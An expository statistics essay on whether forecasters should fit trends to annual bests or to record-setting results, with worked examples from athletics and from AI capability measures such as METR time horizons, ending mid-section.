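# Records or annual bests: which series to use when extrapolating a progress trend

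## How the same results become an annual-best series or a record series

Trend extrapolation is a simple forecasting method in which a forecaster draws a line through past results and extends it to future dates. People apply it to top performances such as running times, throwing distances and the scores of artificial intelligence (AI) models on standard tests. They first have to choose which results to use. Some use the best result of each year, whether or not it beat those of earlier years, while others use only the records. Both series come from the same results, but their trend lines can differ in height and slope, and they suit different forecasts.

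### Three series from one list

In a made-up contest, many people compete every year for a score, and higher scores are better. The best scores of nine successive years are 50, 53, 52, 57, 58, 60, 61, 66 and 65. These nine numbers are the *annual bests*. The *running best* is the highest score anyone has reached up to a given year, so it stays flat until someone beats it. The *record-setters* are only the results that beat every earlier result, each listed with its date.

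| Year | Annual best | Running best | Record-setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 3 | 52 | 53 | none |
| 4 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 5 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 8 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 9 | 65 | 66 | none |

No result in year 3 beat the 53 from year 2, and none in year 9 beat the 66 from year 8. In those two years, the running best repeats the previous figure and the list of record-setters has no entry. If *z*ₜ is the annual best of year *t*, the running best is *y*ₜ = max(*z*₁, …, *z*ₜ), and year *t* has a record-setter when *z*ₜ is greater than *y*ₜ₋₁. The first year counts as a record by convention, since there was nothing to beat.

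Anyone who has the annual bests can work out the other two columns, but not the other way round. From the records alone, a reader can tell only that the best in year 3 was no higher than 53, not that it was 52. Statisticians call such a value censored, and Smith (1988) used methods for censored data to fit trends to athletics records.

Several records can be set in one year, which the table doesn't show. Suppose that in year 8 one person scored 63 in March and another scored 66 in October. Both results broke the old record of 61, so a dated list of records includes both, but a series with one number per year includes only the 66. Adam and Tawn (2016), in *Modelling Record Times in Sport with Extreme Value Methods*, therefore distinguish "annual record data", which they derive from annual bests, from "actual record data", which include every record.

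From here on, a higher number means a better result. In races the lower time wins, so the forecaster has to put a minus sign in front of each time or convert the times to speeds. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, gave the running events in their worldwide data as average speeds in metres per second. Either method leaves the same results as records, because the shortest time becomes the highest number. Converting to speeds can still change the shape of the trend, however. A marathon is 42,195 metres long, so a runner who improves from 2 hours 10 minutes to 2 hours 5 minutes gains about 0.22 metres per second, and one who then improves to 2 hours gains about 0.23 more. Steady progress in minutes is therefore slightly accelerating progress in speed, so a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

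### Fitting the line

The usual way to draw the line is least squares. For a line *a* + *bt*, the forecaster measures how far each result lies above or below it, squares those misses, adds them up, and picks the *a* and *b* that make the total as small as possible. Squaring stops misses above and below from cancelling out, and it makes one large miss cost more than several small ones. The slope has a short formula:

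*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*z*ₜ − *z̄*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

Here *t̄* is the average year and *z̄* is the average score. For the nine annual bests, the average year is 5 and the average score is 58. The numerator is 120 and the denominator is 60, so the slope is 2 points a year and the line is 48 + 2*t*. Extending the line by one year gives 68 for year 10.

The same arithmetic on the other two columns gives slightly different answers:

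| Series | Points in the fit | Slope per year | Value in year 10 | Line reaches 70 in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual bests | 9 | 2.00 | 68.0 | 11.0 |
| Running best | 9 | 2.03 | 68.4 | 10.8 |
| Record-setters | 7 | 2.02 | 68.5 | 10.7 |

Only three annual bests, those of years 3, 7 and 9, are below the annual-best line, and two of them are from the only two years without a new record. Leaving out those two years raises the line. The running best keeps an entry for both years but replaces each year's score with an older, higher one, which also raises the line. The half-point difference is small compared with the one or two points by which individual years miss the line, but these data are tidy, with a record in seven of the nine years.

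If a quantity grows by a constant factor, its logarithms lie on a straight line, so a straight line fits them better than the raw values. For example, the base-2 logarithms of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The raw values curve upwards on an ordinary chart, and a straight line through the early ones soon falls far below the later ones. If a line through the natural logarithms has slope β, the *doubling time*, which is how long the quantity takes to double, is ln 2 / β, or about 0.693 / β. Least squares on the logarithms measures misses as ratios, so a result at twice the trend counts as heavily as one at half of it.

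METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) regressed the logarithm of the horizon on each model's release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or grew about 3.4 times a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, which supports using the logarithm. Some other measures of AI progress need no logarithm. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, as rising in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024.

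Taking logarithms never changes which results are records, and neither does converting times to speeds. A forecaster has to choose the scale and the series separately.

### Three things a forecaster may want

People who ask where a trend is heading may have quite different questions in mind.

One question is how good next year's best result will be. Annual bests measure this most directly, since the forecast is the next entry in the series. That result may well be below the standing record. In the made-up contest, a forecaster at the end of year 8 should have allowed for a 65. A running best cannot fall, so its next entry shows where the record will stand a year from now rather than how good that year's best result will be.

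Another question is when somebody will first pass a given mark. The first result to pass a mark above the current record is itself a record, so the record series shows when past marks were first passed. In the example, somebody first reached 66 in year 8, but the annual-best line does not reach it until year 9. The line tends to lag because it runs through the middle of the annual bests, while a first crossing needs only one unusually good year. The same gap appears in a 2014 article on the marathon in the statistics magazine Significance. Its model predicted that the year's best marathon time would drop below two hours between 2030 and 2037, and its author added that the world record might do so a few years earlier.

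The public usually hears about dates of this kind. The statistician behind Monash Lens' *Kenya's Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier* (2026) had predicted in October 2023 that the first official marathon under two hours would come in March 2027. Sawe ran it on 26 April 2026. For AI, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends lines through METR's horizons to find when they reach a skilled person's workday (8 hours), workweek (40), workmonth (167) and workyear (2,000).

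One can also predict the level of the next record without predicting when it will be set. *Statistical Prediction of Future Sports Records Based on Record Values* (2023) does this using only record-setting results. For running events, its formula uses the latest record, the number of records so far and a fixed upper limit on the times considered. The method was not designed to measure the pace of progress and is a poor guide to it, because it uses no calendar dates and assumes that the underlying results do not improve over time.

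The third target is the pace of progress, meaning how fast underlying ability improves, apart from the luck of particular days and competitors. Annual bests come closer to this than records do because they fall in poor years as well as rise in good ones. They are still an indirect measure, since each is the top result of a whole field and can rise because more people entered, even if nobody became more able. Gembris and his co-authors make this point about athletics, comparing a growing number of participants to a compression of the time axis.

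Records are even further away. In *The Stats Are In*, Hof-Mahoney (2026) calls record-breaking a weak measure of how much track and field has changed, because one or two extraordinary athletes can redefine an event, as Mondo Duplantis has done in the pole vault. He prefers to look at depth, the level of the many athletes behind the leader. Where the data exist, depth would serve the third target better than either series, but it does not directly answer the other two questions.

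A forecaster can fit a model to one series and use it to forecast another. A Lancaster University account of a model that Alec Stephenson and Jonathan Tawn fitted to annual best times shows two lines for the 800 and 1500 metres. One is the model's expected best for each year, and the other is the world record, taken from results simulated with the same model. This method gives the date a threshold is first crossed from annual bests, but the forecaster has to model the scatter around the trend as well as the trend itself.

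### Which results are available

In practice the choice often depends on which data are available. Records are better documented. Each has a date, and an official body has usually checked it. *Track & Field News*, for example, prints world records as ratified by World Athletics, the sport's governing body. Records also tend to go back further. Adam and Tawn found them well documented, but annual bests were hard to find for the early years of an event, and for swimming they had to use the times of Olympic gold medallists instead. The gap is narrower in some sports than in others. For track and field, Wei and Liu, writing in *The Sport Journal*, collected both yearly bests and world records for 24 events from 1900 to 2018.

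The main reason to use annual bests is that they cover years without a new record. The *Significance* article counts nine years in which Belayneh Dinsamo's 1988 marathon record held. A list of records has no entries for those years, so a forecaster with only that list could not tell whether runners came within seconds of the record every season or had dropped well behind it. Annual bests distinguish these cases and also supply more points for the fit. The article had 27 yearly bests from 1988 to 2014, of which 10 were world records. Gembris and his co-authors preferred data from every year for much the same reason, arguing that it gives better estimates of the average and spread of results than record-breaking events alone.

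### The counterpart in AI

Many published AI trend lines closely resemble the record series. The analyst plots models by release date and fits the line only to *frontier models*, here meaning models that had the best score on the measure when they came out. A model released behind the leader is left out, just as year 3 is left out of the list of record-setters. When METR (2026) recalculated its horizons on a larger set of tasks, it covered 14 of its earlier 33 models and counted 11 of those 14 as state of the art. It omitted some of the other 19 because they had been far from the frontier at release and so were unlikely to change the trend.

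Fast progress may be one reason for the habit. Annual bests for 2019 to 2025 would have given Kwa and colleagues at most seven points, compared with the 12 frontier models they measured. With a doubling time of 207 days, annual points would also be more than one doubling apart. The time needed for testing probably matters too, since an evaluation on METR's tasks typically takes one to two weeks or more.

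Whether a model counts as a record-setter depends on which models have been tested. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 the list had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If an untested model was the best at its release, the running best is too low from then on, and a later model can enter the series as a record-setter without beating it.

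## What probability theory says about records and annual bests

Luck produces new records even when nobody is getting better. A forecaster who uses records to measure progress therefore has to know how many records luck alone would produce and how much it would raise the running best. Both questions have simple answers if one year's results don't affect the next.

### Records without progress

Suppose that annual bests are independent draws from the same distribution and never tie. The highest of the first *t* annual bests is then equally likely to have come in any of those *t* years, so the chance of a new record in year *t* is 1/*t*. Statisticians call this chance the *record rate*. It is 50% in year 2, 10% in year 10 and 1% in year 100. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, because the argument uses only the order of the annual bests.

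Adding up the yearly chances gives the expected number of records in *n* years:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58

That makes an average of 2.9 records in the first 10 years and 5.2 in the first 100, counting the first year as a record. The standard deviation across contests is 1.2 records over 10 years and 1.9 over 100, by the variance formula in Devroye (1988).

Weather comes close to meeting the assumptions. *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (Glick, 1978) counts record highs and record lows for each calendar month in 65 years of monthly rain and snow totals for Vancouver, reading every series both forwards and backwards. The 48 counts average 4.77, and the formula gives 4.76. That match is closer than one should expect, and the same counts for Glick's sunshine data average 4.67. Glick found that people usually guess more than five records. He also noted that the simple model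 does not fit athletics, where records are broken far more often, and that an unusually large number of records is evidence of a trend. In 100 years without progress, the chance of ten or more record highs is below 5%.

By the same reasoning, the record after *t* years has probability *t*/(*t* + *k*) of surviving the next *k* years, because that is the chance that the best of all *t* + *k* years came in the first *t*. If there is no underlying progress, the record after 20 years therefore has an even chance of standing for another 20. The average wait for the next record is infinite, because a few extremely long waits dominate the average.

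The number of records does not depend on the distribution, but the height of the running best does. A common choice for annual bests is the *Gumbel distribution*, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, which often describes the largest of many results well. Under it, the probability that an annual best is below *x* is

*F*(*x*) = exp(−e^(−(*x* − μ)/σ))

Here μ is the location of the peak and σ is the scale, a measure of the spread. The standard deviation is about 1.28σ. The running best after *t* years is below *x* only if all *t* annual bests are, so its probability is *F*(*x*) multiplied by itself *t* times:

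*F*(*x*)^*t* = exp(−*t* e^(−(*x* − μ)/σ)) = exp(−e^(−(*x* − μ − σ ln *t*)/σ))

After *t* years, the running best follows the original Gumbel curve moved up by σ ln *t*. Its expected value rises by σ ln 20, about 3.0σ, between years 1 and 20, even though nobody has improved. Half of that rise comes in the first four or five years. A least-squares line through the running best over those 20 years has an expected slope of 0.13σ a year, while a line through the annual bests has an expected slope of zero.

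A series that lists only the record-setters still rises when all years are alike. In that case, the value of the best result so far does not depend on the year it occurred, so a record set in year *t* is on average exactly as high as the running best in year *t*. The record-setters therefore follow the same rising curve, and most of them come early, where it is steepest.

The spurious rise shrinks as a contest ages, and between years 81 and 100 it is only 0.21σ. But if a forecaster discards the first 80 years and starts a new running best in year 81, the full 3.0σ rise returns. It is safer to carry the old record into the new window.

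### How much of athletics luck can explain

Gembris and colleagues used a no-progress model to find which athletics records needed an explanation other than luck. For each event, they took the mean and standard deviation of the annual bests in a reference period, assumed that later annual bests would come from the same distribution, and calculated the expected best result of the whole later period. They used a normal distribution, for which the best of 12 years is expected to be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten years 1.54. Then they checked whether the actual best fell within two standard errors of the expected best.

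Their first data set covered 22 men's events at the German championships. They used 1973–84 as the reference period and 1985–96 as the test period. The best result of the test period was clearly better than the forecast range in only four events: the discus, the 110 metres hurdles and the two walks. In the other 18, luck was enough to explain the best result.

Several of the other 18 events also seem to have improved, but too little to push the best of 12 years outside the range expected from luck. A separate test on the averages of the annual bests found a shift between the two periods in 11 of the 22 events, ten of them towards better results. The threshold was lenient (10%), so a couple of these shifts may be chance.

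In the worldwide results, by contrast, 11 of 19 events fell outside the range expected from chance, with the 1980s as reference and the 1990s as test. Two of these, the discus and the hammer, fell short of the range, so nine events (47%) improved by more than chance would explain. In the 100 metres, the forecast for the best of the 1990s was 10.09 metres per second (9.91 seconds), and the actual best was 10.22 (9.79 seconds). In the 110 metres hurdles, the forecast was 12.92 seconds and the result 12.91. Gembris and colleagues concluded that true improvement had occurred in 20–50% of the world-record disciplines.

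The choice of a normal distribution matters because a Gumbel distribution allows higher records by luck. With the same mean and standard deviation, the upper edge of the range for the 1990s would be about 3.8 standard deviations above the 1980s mean under a Gumbel distribution, compared with 2.7 under a normal one. When the test is repeated with the Gumbel distribution, using the figures that Gembris and colleagues printed for each event, six of the nine events still pass: the 100, 200 and 1500 metres, the 5 and 10 kilometres and the steeplechase. The 400 metres, the marathon and the triple jump fail. The case for real progress in the 1990s therefore holds under both distributions for about a third of the events and depends on the assumed tail for a few more.

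### Adding steady progress

Ballerini and Resnick (1987), in *Records in the presence of a linear trend*, proved results on how records behave in the long run when the trend in annual bests rises by *c* every year and the scatter around it stays the same. They used 400 and 800 metre races as illustrations. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, work through the case of Gumbel scatter, which gives the simplest formulas.

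Older years are now weaker rivals. Last year's trend was *c* lower than this year's, and for a Gumbel distribution a shift down by *c* has the same effect as counting the year as only a fraction *w* = exp(−*c*/σ) of a full year. The year before counts as *w*², and so on. The chance that year *t* brings a record is its share of the total:

record rate in year *t* = 1 / (1 + *w* + *w*² + … + *w*^(*t*−1)) = (1 − *w*) / (1 − *w*^*t*)

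Without progress, *w* is 1 and the rate is 1/*t* as before. Progress makes *w*^*t* shrink towards zero, so the record rate settles at 1 − exp(−*c*/σ) and stays there for as long as the progress lasts.

The height of the running best follows from the same sum. Without progress, *t* full years lifted the running best by σ ln *t*. Here the equivalent number of full years is 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, so the running best is σ ln(1 + *w* + *w*² + …) above the trend in annual bests. That sum is one divided by the record rate. In the long run the gap is therefore

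−σ ln(1 − exp(−*c*/σ))

Both results depend only on *c*/σ, the ratio of a year's progress to the scatter. The last two columns below show the expected slope of a least-squares line through the running best when the line starts in the first year of the contest.

| *c*/σ | Long-run record rate | Long-run gap | Running-best slope, years 1–10 | Running-best slope, years 1–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.35σ | 0.28σ | 0.19σ |
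| 0.5 | 39% | 0.93σ | 0.58σ | 0.52σ |
| 2 | 86% | 0.15σ | 2.01σ | 2.00σ |

Once the gap has stopped growing, the running best and the annual bests both rise by *c* a year. Until then the running best rises faster than that, because the widening gap adds to its slope. At *c*/σ = 0.1, its slope is almost three times the true pace over the first ten years and still nearly double over the first 20. The gap takes about 3σ/*c* years to come within 0.05σ of its final size, which is 30 years in the first row, six in the second and less than two in the third.

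The two series can have the same slope and still reach a given mark at different dates. When progress is 0.1σ a year, the annual-best trend is 2.35σ behind the expected running best, so it reaches the mark 23.5 years later. The delay is just under two years at *c*/σ = 0.5 and less than a month at *c*/σ = 2. When progress is fast relative to the noise, the choice of series hardly matters for either the slope or the date.

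The made-up contest at the start was of this fast kind. Its annual bests rose by 2 points a year and scattered around the line with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. That corresponds to a σ of about 1, so the ratio was close to 2. The formula then gives an expected total of about eight records in nine years, and there were seven. AI measures that multiply every year may well belong in the same row.

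The marathon is closer to the middle row. In the *Significance* article, 10 of the 27 yearly bests were world records, or 37%. Solving 1 − exp(−*c*/σ) = 0.37 gives *c*/σ = 0.46, although with so few years the count is compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.46 the gap is almost exactly σ, so a forecaster who confused the two series would be off by about two years' progress.

The effect of warming on the rate of temperature records depends on the ratio of the trend to the scatter. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews studies in which each calendar day has its own series of yearly temperatures. Warming per year was about 1% of the standard deviation of those temperatures, which was enough to raise the rate of heat records by about 27% after 30 years. At 202 European stations between 1975 and 2005, the ratio was about 1.5%, and heat records were around 40% more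 frequent than expected without warming. Temperatures vary more in the middle of the United States, so the ratio is lower there and the effect on records is weaker. Monthly averages vary less than daily temperatures, so the same warming can produce monthly records at many times the no-trend rate.

The formulas also cover decline. Suppose that ability falls by 0.1σ a year. After 20 years the trend in annual bests is 1.9σ lower than at the start, but the expected running best is 2.2σ higher, because lucky early years raise it and it can never fall. There would be about three records in the contest's entire history, counting the first. Anyone with only the records would see two improvements followed by a long period without any, and might mistake the decline for a plateau.

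### More entrants

A growing field raises both series even if nobody becomes more able. The best of *n* independent Gumbel draws is below *x* only if all *n* are, so the earlier calculation applies with entrants in place of years. The expected best is therefore σ ln *n* higher with *n* entrants than with one, and each doubling of the field adds σ ln 2, or about 0.69σ. Two years with a field of the same size give the same expected best as one year with a field twice as large, which is the compression of the time axis that Gembris and colleagues described.

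Here σ measures how much annual bests vary from year to year, which is usually much less than competitors differ from one another. If individual results follow a normal distribution, going from 1,000 to 2,000 entrants raises the expected best by only about 0.2 of the standard deviation among individuals. German reunification increased the population from about 60 to 80 million, which under the Gumbel formula improves the expected annual best by 0.29σ. Gembris and colleagues expected little effect on the championships and found little, except in the walks, where athletes from the former East Germany dominated the first championships after reunification.

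Human height is a useful example because people don't train for it. Gembris and colleagues compared the tallest people on record in several countries. The Dutch were taller on average than Americans (1.825 metres against 1.755), but the tallest person in the United States was taller than the tallest in the Netherlands (2.31 metres against 2.23). The United States had about 17 times as many people. The effect can be much larger when group sizes differ more. In a simulation in *Case Study*, from Calling Bullshit, a teaching site on misleading statistics, the top score among ten people was less than a third of the top score among a million, though all the scores came from the same distribution.

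An even simpler rule for records holds for any distribution. If entrants in every year are equally good, the all-time best is equally likely to belong to any one of them. So the chance of a record this year equals this year's share of everyone who has ever competed. If the field grows by a constant factor λ each year, that share approaches 1 − 1/λ. With 5% growth a year, a record would be set in about 5% of years.

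This gives a rough test of whether growth alone can explain a run of records. To produce the marathon's rate of 37%, the field would have had to grow by 59% every year, or more than 100,000-fold between 1988 and 2014. It could not have grown that much, so growth cannot explain the marathon records unless the newcomers were much better than the runners already there. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) recounts a similar finding by the statistician Mark Yang, who concluded in 1975 that population growth was not the main reason Olympic records fell so fast.

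Separating field growth from progress is much harder when growth explains only part of the improvement. If individual results follow a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, a field that grows by a factor of λ each year raises the expected annual best by σ ln λ a year. The annual bests then have exactly the same distribution as those of a field of constant size whose results improve at that pace, so a forecaster can't distinguish the two with any amount of data on annual bests or records. Doing so requires counting the entrants or looking at results further down the field.

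Berdahl and colleagues mention one possible clue for other distributions. They write that one record makes another soon afterwards more likely under a steady trend and less likely under a widening spread, a family of models in which they include growing fields. They add that the clue is hard to use when the data contain only the records. It may also be misleading, because according to Wergen's review, one record makes another more likely under a steady trend only if the upper tail is heavier than exponential. With thinner tails, such as the normal distribution's, one record makes another less likely, and with Gumbel scatter records are independent.

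### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that years are independent, but in sport they often are not. A dominant athlete can hold the annual best for years, and Berdahl and colleagues give the example of Sergey Bubka, who set 19 pole vault records within a decade. They also note that the men's 100 metres record fell in every year from 2005 to 2009. In *Record Breaking and Temporal Clustering*, Toxvaerd (2005) tested records in the mile, the marathon, the one-hour run and the long jump, and rejected the hypothesis of no clustering in all four. He suggests that a record after a long quiet period spurs other athletes to greater effort. However, Gembris and colleagues found that the same athlete hardly ever had the annual best two years running in their data, which they took as a sign of independence.

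Dependence between years affects the long-run results less than the exact numbers. Ballerini and Resnick allowed neighbouring years to be related, so long as the pattern of scatter did not change over time, and still obtained limits for the record rate. Gouet, López and Sanz (2015), in *Records from stationary observations subject to a random trend*, also let the yearly progress vary at random. But the value 1 − exp(−*c*/σ) assumes independent years with Gumbel-distributed scatter. Five records in a row are also weaker evidence of fast progress when records cluster than when they are independent.

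A wider spread in annual bests can be mistaken for progress, because it tends to produce better records even when the mean stays the same. In the worldwide data of Gembris and colleagues, the standard deviation of annual bests was on average 14% larger in the 1990s than in the 1980s. That increase alone would raise the expected best of ten years from 1.54 to about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, using the 1980s standard deviation. A series of annual bests shows the wider spread, but a list of records leaves out the years that didn't set one.

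The assumption about the shape of the upper tail matters most for records and is the hardest to check. If results have a firm upper limit, luck soon brings the running best close to it, and the spurious rise slows faster than σ ln *t* does. Even slight progress then shows up in the record rate. For results spread evenly over a fixed range, Franke and colleagues' approximation implies that a trend of 0.1% of the range per year raises the record rate in year 30 from 3.3% to about 4.8%.

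Very heavy tails have the opposite effect. If the trend rises by *c* a year, a result from *j* years ago can still be the record only if it was roughly *cj* or more above the trend at the time. *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables with a linear trend* (2011) explains that the record rate stays above zero in the long run if the probabilities of such results, summed over all past years, are finite in total, as they are whenever the distribution has a finite mean. If the mean is infinite, extreme results keep outpacing the trend. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020), in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, prove that the record rate then falls to zero however fast the trend rises. Running speeds and throwing distances have much lighter tails than this because bodies have limits. For quantities without an obvious ceiling, a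 single freak result could keep the running best flat through many years of real progress.

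## Estimating a trend from records alone and from annual bests

The formulas for record rates give the expected records for a known trend and scatter, but a forecaster usually knows the records and wants to estimate the trend. A least-squares line through the records estimates it poorly because it ignores the years in which nobody set a record. Smith proposed a better method in 1988 that uses those years too and still needs only the list of records.

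### Smith's likelihood

The method starts with a model of all the annual bests, including those that set no record. In the simplest version, the best result of year *t* is *a* + *bt* plus a random miss. The trend parameters *a* and *b* are the height and slope of the line, and the spread parameter σ is the typical size of a miss. Let *f* be the probability density of a miss (the height of the bell curve at a given point) and *F* the probability that a miss is below a given value.

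Each year then contributes one factor:

- In a record year, the forecaster knows the annual best exactly. The factor is the density of that result, *f*(*y*ₜ − *a* − *bt*). If several records fell in the same year, Smith used only the last and best of them.
- In a year without a record, the forecaster knows only that the annual best fell short of the standing record, *y*ₜ₋₁. The factor is the probability of falling short, *F*(*y*ₜ₋₁ − *a* − *bt*).

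Multiplying the factors gives the *likelihood*, which measures how well a particular line and spread account for the whole history:

*L*(*a*, *b*, σ) = ∏ *f*(*y*ₜ − *a* − *bt*) × ∏ *F*(*y*ₜ₋₁ − *a* − *bt*)

The first product covers the record years, and the second covers the quiet years. A computer searches for the values of *a*, *b* and σ that maximize *L*. If the forecaster has every annual best, all the years go into the first product, so the two data sets differ only in what the quiet years contribute to *L*.

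With Gumbel scatter the logarithm of the likelihood is short enough to show how the method works. Let *u*ₜ = (*y*ₜ − *a* − *bt*)/σ be the height of the running best above the line, measured in units of σ, and let *R* be the number of records. Then

log *L* = −*R* log σ − Σ *u*ₜ (record years) − Σ e^(−*u*ₜ) (all years)

Moving the line up towards the records improves the middle term. It also worsens the last term, and the closer the line comes to the running best, the faster that term grows. Quiet years appear only in the last term, so they always pull the line down. (In this version *a* + *bt* follows the peak of the Gumbel curve, and the average annual best is 0.58σ higher.)

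Assuming normal scatter, the method gives a slope of 2.00 points a year and a value of 68.0 in year 10 when applied to the made-up contest's records. The line through all nine annual bests gave the same figures, while the regression on record-setters gave 68.5 for year 10. Under the fitted model, the chance of falling short of the standing record was 17% in year 3, when the record was 53, and 49% in year 9, when it was 66. Given that both years did fall short, their expected bests are about 52.4 and 65.1, compared with actual scores of 52 and 65. The agreement is this close partly by luck and partly because seven of the nine years had records, so the method had to estimate only two annual bests.

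This method and a regression on record-setters differ more when records stop. Suppose nobody beats 66 in years 10 and 11 either. The list of record-setters has no new entry, so the regression line still gives 70.5 for year 11. Under Smith's fitted line, the chance of falling short of 66 was 3% in year 10 and about 0.01% in year 11. Probabilities this small make the old line very unlikely, so refitting must give a flatter slope or a larger spread. A regression on the running best also changes after years without a record, but it counts each of those years as another 66.

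Smith's method also corrects for the spurious rise in the running best, because it estimates the trend in annual bests. When the data begin partway through a contest's history, the first year's best should count as a record only if it beat the existing record.

Multiplying the yearly factors is correct only if the years are independent. If one year's result affects the next, the likelihood has to account for every combination of unseen results that could have filled the gaps, and it can become an integral with many dimensions. *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* (1993) approximates such integrals by random simulation, so the results can be dependent and their average can shift over time. Its worked example is the Olympic high jump.

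### The mile and the marathon

Smith fitted several models to the records for the mile and the marathon. The mile record improved linearly from 1931 onwards. The marathon record improved steadily until 1965 and only slightly after that, so one straight line would not fit the whole period.

He also compared distributions for the scatter. Extreme-value theory gives a reason to expect the *generalised extreme value distribution* when each number is the best of very many similar results. This family includes the Gumbel distribution and has an extra shape parameter, ξ, which determines whether results have a finite limit. But in both events, a normal distribution fitted at least as well as the extreme-value ones.

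One possible reason is that a year of top-level races contains too few serious attempts for the theory to apply well. A short list of records is also a weak test, since the distributions differ most in their far tails. The Gumbel formulas are convenient, but Smith's result for these two races gives no special reason to prefer them. The choice of distribution matters most for questions about luck, as it did for the world records of the 1990s.

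A later application shows how easily the censoring can go wrong. *When might we see a marathon world record of less than two hours* (*Significance*, 2014) fitted Smith's model to 27 yearly best speeds, with a linear trend and Gumbel scatter. For comparison, it fitted an ordinary regression line to the same speeds. That line ran below the world records, while the trend from Smith's model followed them closely.

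This result is surprising because both methods estimate the trend in annual bests. With records in 37% of the years, the trend should be about one σ below the running best with either method. A footnote in the article may explain the discrepancy. It describes the bests of years without a record as censored at their own values, whereas Smith censored them at the standing record. If the software treated those values as minimums, the fitted line would move up towards the records. The censoring was also unnecessary, since all 27 annual bests were available and each could have contributed its density to the likelihood.

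### Two races with both series

Measuring what a forecaster loses by having only the records requires both series for the same event. Adam and Tawn had both for the women's 1500 and 3000 metres from 1972 to 1992. In *Modelling Record Times in Sport with Extreme Value Methods* (Malaysian Journal of Mathematical Sciences, January 2016), they reduced each set of 21 annual bests to its records and fitted a version of Smith's likelihood to those records.

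They worked with times in seconds, so lower is better here. Their trend falls quickly at first and then levels off:

μ(*t*) = α − β(1 − e^(−γ*t*))

Here *t* is the number of years since 1971, α is the starting level, β is the total improvement the trend eventually reaches, and γ sets how fast it gets there. The scatter follows a generalised extreme value distribution with spread σ and shape ξ. The estimates below are from records alone, with standard errors in brackets.

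| Parameter | 1500 m | 3000 m |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level α (seconds) | 248 (29) | 548 (9) |
| Eventual improvement β (seconds) | 8.9 (31.1) | 37.7 (13.9) |
| Speed of improvement γ (per year) | 0.251 (0.609) | 0.212 (0.212) |
| Spread σ (seconds) | 4.79 (14.03) | 4.12 (7.23) |
| Shape ξ | −0.567 (2.546) | −0.020 (1.110) |

For the 1500 metres, these figures are close to useless. The estimated improvement is 8.9 seconds with a standard error of 31.1, so the 95% interval runs from a decline of about 52 seconds to an improvement of about 70 seconds. The 3000 metres records do show that runners improved, but the eventual gain could be anything from about 10 to 65 seconds.

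The 95% intervals for the shape parameter ξ are −5.6 to 5.0 for the 1500 metres and −2.2 to 2.2 for the 3000 metres. (The estimate and standard error for the 1500 metres imply an upper end of 4.4, but the difference has no practical effect.) In Adam and Tawn's notation, a negative ξ means times have a finite limit, zero gives the Gumbel distribution, and a value of 1 or more gives a tail so heavy that the mean is infinite. Both intervals include values that imply a firm limit just beyond the trend and values that imply tails no running event could have.

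Such uncertainty is unavoidable with so few records. Over the 21 years, runners broke the 1500 metre record three times and the 3000 metre record six times, and the model has five parameters to estimate. The years without a record add little information about the trend, because many different trends would have made a record unlikely in those years.

If the scatter is Gumbel and the forecaster already knows its spread, one can calculate exactly how little information a record series gives about the line's height. The precision of the height depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood, to which each year contributes e^(−*u*ₜ)/σ². On average, e^(−*u*ₜ) is 1 for a measured annual best, while for a year in a record series it is exactly the chance that the year brings a record. A record series therefore gives about as much information about the height as the same number of annual bests as it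 has records. A century without progress gives an expected 5.2 records, or about as much information as five annual bests. At a record rate of 10%, the standard error of the height is about three times as large with the records alone as with all the annual bests. The estimate is even less precise if the spread and shape must also be estimated.

Adam and Tawn then took α, β and γ from a fit to all the annual bests and estimated only the spread and shape from the records. This reduced the standard error of the shape parameter. With records alone, a fast time followed by a long period without a new record could mean that runners improved and then stopped improving (a moving trend with little scatter), or that one runner had an exceptional day while the general level stayed the same (a flat trend with a long tail). Annual bests distinguish these cases because they return to the old level after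 an exceptional day but stay near the new level after a real improvement. Once the trend is known, each record's distance from it is also known, and only the spread and shape of those distances remain to be estimated.

The narrower interval is somewhat too narrow because fixing the trend treats α, β and γ as exact. The exercise also has no direct use in an event with annual bests, where a forecaster would fit those instead. It does show that estimating the tail of the distribution from records requires information about the trend from another source.

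A good fit is also weak evidence with so few records. To check their models, Adam and Tawn subtracted the estimated trend from each record and compared the differences with the fitted distribution. In years without a record, they knew only a limit on this difference, so they used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The fit was acceptable in both events, even though the parameter intervals were very wide. Many different trends would presumably have passed the same check.

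### Taking the trend from the Olympics

For swimming, Adam and Tawn took the trend from a proxy series, the winning times at the Olympic Games. Their example is the men's 400 metre freestyle from 1908 to 2004. They fitted a smooth curve to the winning times, with a penalty for sharp bends, and used the curve as the trend for the world record series.

The second part of their method uses the dates of the records as well as the years. Annual data treat a record that lasted two weeks much like one that lasted eleven months. Adam and Tawn instead modelled fast swims as a *point process*, a model in which events occur at random moments at a rate that may change over time. With Gumbel scatter and higher numbers meaning better results, the expected number of performances per year that beat a mark *r* is

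exp(−(*r* − μ(*t*))/σ)

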